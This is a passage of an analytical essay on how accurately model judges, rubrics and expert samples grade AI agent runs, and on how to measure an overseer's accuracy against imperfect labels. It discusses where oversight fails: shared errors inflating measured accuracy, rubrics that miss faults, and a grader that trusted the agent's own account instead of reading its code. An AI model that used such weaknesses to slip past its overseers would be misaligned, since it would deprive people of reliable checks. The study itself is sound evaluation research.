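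In one task, the agent plays a strategist at an investment firm. It gets 297 files of historical stock-market data and must advise a committee on which kinds of stock still earn extra returns, and in which regions. A program checks eight criteria, such as whether the workbook opens and whether the briefing gives the right starting month for an emerging-market series. A model judge scores another 15 criteria from 0 to 10, including whether the agent compared the regions over the same period.

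The program's score is the share of its criteria that pass. The model's score is its average mark across its own criteria, divided by 10. WorkForge stores the two scores separately, so an experimenter can tell how much of a label depends on the model's grading.

The WorkForge team tested the scores by using them to choose training data. They built three sets of 1,000 runs, each using a different score with a cutoff of 0.7: the program's, the model's, or the average of the two. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, the model trained on the third set scored 22.1, compared with 14.9 and 15.6 for the others. This is good evidence that the two scores carry different information, but it doesn't show that either is accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, one judge became less accurate in all four settings when it gave marks from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts,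 yet models trained on its marks did better in seven of eight comparisons. The WorkForge team acknowledges that it has done little to calibrate its graders against experts.

WorkForge still selects for checkable tasks to some extent. The facts in the files determine which tasks the pipeline can propose, so it is unlikely to propose a task whose quality depends mostly on things the files don't record.

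### Grading a report against another report

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, trained research agents partly on open-ended questions that call for a long report. Each rubric has four fixed headings: instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. Under each heading, a model writes criteria for the particular question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also writes a reference report, and a judge model reads it alongside the agent's report and marks both on every criterion. The agent's score is

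J(agent) / (J(agent) + J(reference)),

where J is a report's weighted average mark on a scale from 0 to 1. Two equally good reports give 0.5, while an agent's report with a mark of 0.72 against a reference with 0.80 gets 0.47.

Xie and colleagues first tried two simpler schemes. When the judge scored each report alone, about half the scores were close to 1. When it only picked the better report, the agent nearly always lost to the reference. Scoring against the reference report gives a usable scale, but the scores measure quality only relative to what one model wrote. If both reports misread the evidence in the same way and the rubric doesn't mention the error, the agent's score doesn't drop.

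QUEST's counts show how a different grader can change which tasks survive. Open-ended tasks made up 3,000 of its 20,000 candidates, or 15%. The pipeline kept 74% of them but only 35% of the tasks with verifiable answers, so the open-ended share rose to 27%. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, probably because the verifiable tasks also needed a consistent set of constraints and a working script. However, one filter dropped 271 open-ended tasks because the reference report scored too low. It may have removed some of the fuzziest tasks, since these may be the questions on which the model's judgment was weakest.

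Xie and colleagues also tested whether QUEST's scores depend on the judge, a small model with 4 billion parameters. They rescored 45 open-ended tasks with a 20-billion-parameter model from another developer, and each judge ranked the same three reports per task. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of reports that the judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. The mean tau across tasks was 0.674. The judges gave identical rankings on 28 tasks, reversed one pair on 12 and reversed two on 5.

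The two judges therefore agreed on 113 of 135 pairs, or 84%, and disagreed mostly about reports with similar scores. On a more factual question, whether a web page supports the claim that cites it, they agreed in 92% of 500 cases. An experimenter could probably rely on either judge to separate a good report from a bad one, but not to decide close cases. The test also can't reveal faults in the rubrics or the reference reports, because both judges used the same ones.

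### What the rubric leaves out

A rubric can turn a fuzzy task into a list of clear-cut checks. The model-graded criteria published for the investment briefing include treating −99.99 as a missing value and keeping annual returns out of the monthly statistics, which any competent analyst would agree on. The full list also covers whether the recommendation is consistent with the evidence, which takes more judgment. A briefing could still do well on the published criteria and recommend a foolish investment.

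*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang et al., 2026) presents a benchmark in which three of the nine domains are open-ended. For these, a model writes the question and its rubric in a single step. One question asks which relationships between artists should influence a music festival's schedule. The top mark requires at least three relevant relationships with clear explanations, the next requires two, and the one below that requires one. A grader could apply much of this rubric by counting, and an answer that missed the most important relationship could still get full marks. Other criteria are vague, such as whether a product title would "resonate emotionally" with its target market.

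A judge can do worse with a poor rubric than with none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose the better of two answers, with and without a generated rubric. They used JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and PPE, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers.

| Rubric | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Accuracy on PPE |
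|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined in several rounds | 73.3% | 73.7% |

The 42.9% result looks worse than guessing, though ties may have contributed, since a rubric can give both answers the same score. Shen and colleagues blame criteria that are missing, overlap or favor the worse answer. Their refinement splits any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers meet, and the average list grows from about 7 criteria to about 20. That suggests the first lists left out a good deal. But the method also removes bad criteria and changes the weights, so the improvement doesn't show the effect of missing criteria alone.

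One of its filters also discards any criterion that favors a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. This is debatable, because the weaker model may really be better on some criteria, and the filter would remove them.

In QUEST's own audit, five people inspected 100 open-ended tasks and found four faulty rubrics, only one of which lacked an important aspect. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who read a finished list may not notice what is missing. Experts could instead rank whole reports without seeing the rubric, and the experimenter could then compare their rankings with the rubric's scores. Xie and colleagues had people rank reports blind on 100 tasks from a public benchmark. The annotators strongly preferred QUEST's reports to those of another open system, Tongyi DeepResearch, and the benchmark's rubrics also scored QUEST's reports much higher. However, the gap was so large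 that even a crude rubric would probably have shown it.

### How often experts accept a model's verdict

In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) built coding tasks from changes that programmers at Meta had already merged. These changes had no recorded tests that could grade a new attempt, so GPT-5.5 compared each agent's patch with the merged one and scored it from 0 to 100. The minimum passing score was between 60 and 80, depending on the benchmark.

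Three engineers reviewed 58 of these verdicts on 30 tasks. They rated 40 correct (69%), 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts failed agents for not guessing details that were in the merged patch but missing from the task description.

The label error rate is therefore 9% if every arguable verdict counts as right and 31% if every one counts as wrong. An overseer that was right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the label errors, would score 83% against the labels in the first case and 65% in the second. Both error rates could be too low, because the engineers saw the grader's reasoning before rating its verdict. Only one engineer reviewed each task, so it is unknown how often the engineers would have agreed.

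Shahidi and colleagues also use a check that needs no expert labels. They accept a benchmark only if models known to be stronger pass more of its tasks. This is a sensible way to find broken benchmarks, but it provides little evidence about whether individual verdicts are correct. In one test, they replaced the grader with one that read only the agent's account of its work, not the code. By average score, this grader still put all five pairs of models in the expected order, although it passed between 90% and 96% of each model's patches. The pipeline rejected it only because a separate rule caps pass rates.

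Shahidi and colleagues suggest removing or rewriting tasks with incomplete descriptions in future versions. This would probably prevent most of the wrong verdicts, but it would also bring back the selection that model graders were supposed to avoid. Real requests often leave details out, and a good overseer has to judge whether the agent filled them in sensibly.

### Scoring one model against another

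If a model supplies the reference label, an overseer's accuracy measures only its agreement with that model. In He and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 grades the open-ended answers and also produces some of them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* scores its judges against the majority vote of three stronger models. One of the three, GPT-OSS-120B, is a larger model from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, one of the judges.

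In the earlier formula m = a − e + 2c, errors that the overseer shares with the label (c) raise its measured accuracy, so a worse overseer can score higher than a better one. Suppose the reference model that supplies the labels is wrong on 20% of fuzzy runs. A closely related overseer is right on 75% of them and shares the reference model's error on 18%, so its measured accuracy is 0.75 − 0.20 + 0.36 = 91%. An unrelated overseer is right on 85% and makes independent errors, so c is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and its measured accuracy is 0.85 − 0.20 + 0.06 = 71%.

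A majority vote among several models helps less when the models make the same mistakes. If three models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. If all three share half of their errors and the rest are independent, the majority is right only 94% of the time.

There is only patchy evidence on how similar different models' errors are. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that models tend to accept wrong solutions that resemble their own reasoning, which is a reason to expect models in the same family to share errors. Shahidi and colleagues compared graders from two families on a related pair of benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 gave scores about 11.5 points higher than GPT-5.5, but both ranked the agents identically. The choice of grader would therefore change many pass-or-fail labels without changing the ranking. But two graders can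 agree on a ranking because both are right or because both overlook the same faults, and we can't determine which from this comparison.

An experimenter can use a sample of expert labels to measure how much the overseer's errors overlap with the reference model's. Among runs that the reference model labeled wrongly, an unrelated overseer with 75% accuracy should make the same mistake about 25% of the time. The related overseer in the example does so 90% of the time.

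### When experts disagree

Expert labels avoid this circularity, but experts often disagree. In METR's larger study, maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

Disagreement limits the score that any overseer can get. If 70% of qualified experts would pass a certain run, two experts chosen at random agree on it with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. An overseer that always sides with the majority matches a random expert 70% of the time, and no overseer can do better on such runs. If the label is instead the majority verdict of three experts, the ceiling rises to

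0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78.

A score of 75% would then be close to perfect, although it would look mediocre without the ceiling beside it.

High agreement can also overstate how reliable annotators are. QUEST's annotators agreed more than 95% of the time after practicing on shared examples, but nearly everything they later audited passed. Two people who each passed a random 97% of items would agree 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa would have corrected for this chance agreement.

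Experts sometimes disagree because both verdicts are reasonable. Luke Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy, and propose asking raters for every rating they would accept instead of forcing them to pick one. A run's label can then be "pass", "fail" or "either", and an overseer is wrong only if its verdict isn't among the acceptable ones.

An overseer that agreed with the grader on the 40 correct Benchmark Factory verdicts and disagreed on the 5 wrong and 13 arguable ones would be 69% accurate against the grader's labels. Measured against correct verdicts, with either verdict accepted on the arguable runs, it would be 100% accurate.

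This kind of scoring also has drawbacks. It is hard to distinguish a good overseer from a careless one using a collection in which most runs are labeled "either", so a study should report how many runs have that label. The scoring may also be unsuitable for safety decisions. If half of the experts think an agent's next step is dangerous, their disagreement does not make allowing it and stopping it equally acceptable.

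### The cost of an expert sample

To estimate an accuracy of about p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an experimenter needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

runs. With p = 0.70 and d = 0.05, n is 323. If three experts each spend an hour on every run, the study takes 969 hours of their time. An hour is a plausible guess for long tasks. QUEST's annotators needed more than that to inspect one task with a verifiable answer, including its rubric and grading script.

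With one expert per run, the same 969 hours would cover 969 runs and reduce the margin to about 3 points, but the experimenter couldn't measure how much experts disagree. A reasonable compromise is to have one expert label most of the runs and three label a random subset.

The catch rate needs a larger sample than overall accuracy because only bad runs count toward it. If 30% of the 323 runs are bad, a catch rate near 70% is based on 97 runs and has a margin of about 9 points. Several runs on the same task also give less information than the same number on different tasks. The Benchmark Factory sample had two runs per task, and the 95% interval for its share of correct verdicts, which accounts for this, is 53% to 83%. Treating the 58 verdicts as independent would have given about 57% to 81%.

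The experts' work is reusable, however. Once they have labeled the runs, an experimenter can score any number of overseers against the same labels.

### Correcting many model labels with a few expert ones

A small expert sample can also correct a large set of cheap model labels. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. Let f be 1 when the overseer matches the model's label on a run and 0 otherwise, and let y be the same for the expert's label. The model labels all N runs, and experts label a random n of them. The estimate of the overseer's accuracy is

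(average of f over N runs) + (average of y − f over n runs).

For example, an overseer matches the model's labels on 80% of 5,000 runs. On a random 323 of those, it matches the model's labels 80% of the time and the experts' labels 72% of the time. The correction is −8 points, so the overseer's estimated agreement with the experts is 72%. The experts' labels alone would give the same figure here, but adding the model's labels on all 5,000 runs can make the estimate more precise.

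How much more precise depends on how often the model's labels differ from the experts'. The variance of the estimate is about

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n,

and y − f is nonzero only on runs where the two labels differ. Using the experts' labels alone, the margin in this example is 4.9 points. If the labels differ on 9% of runs, the lower error rate from Benchmark Factory, the margin falls to 3.3 points, as if the experts had labeled about 690 runs instead of 323. If they differ on 31%, it rises to 6.1 points and the model's labels do more harm than good. The experimenter can avoid this by giving the model's labels less weight, but then they contribute little. The method therefore saves the most expert time on tasks where the model was already a fairly good judge.

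The expert sample has to come from the fuzzy tasks. Experimenters might estimate the correction from crisp runs instead because those are quicker to review. If the correction is −1 point on crisp tasks and −8 on fuzzy ones, this would give an estimate of 79% for the fuzzy tasks instead of 72%, and the narrow margin of error would make the mistake harder to notice. Choosing only fuzzy tasks that experts can judge quickly could cause a similar error.

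No correction applies to kinds of task that the pipeline never proposed. To cover those, the experimenter needs runs on real requests that weren't filtered for checkability, and experts to label them. Without these labels, the experimenter has only the wide worst-case bounds for those kinds of task.
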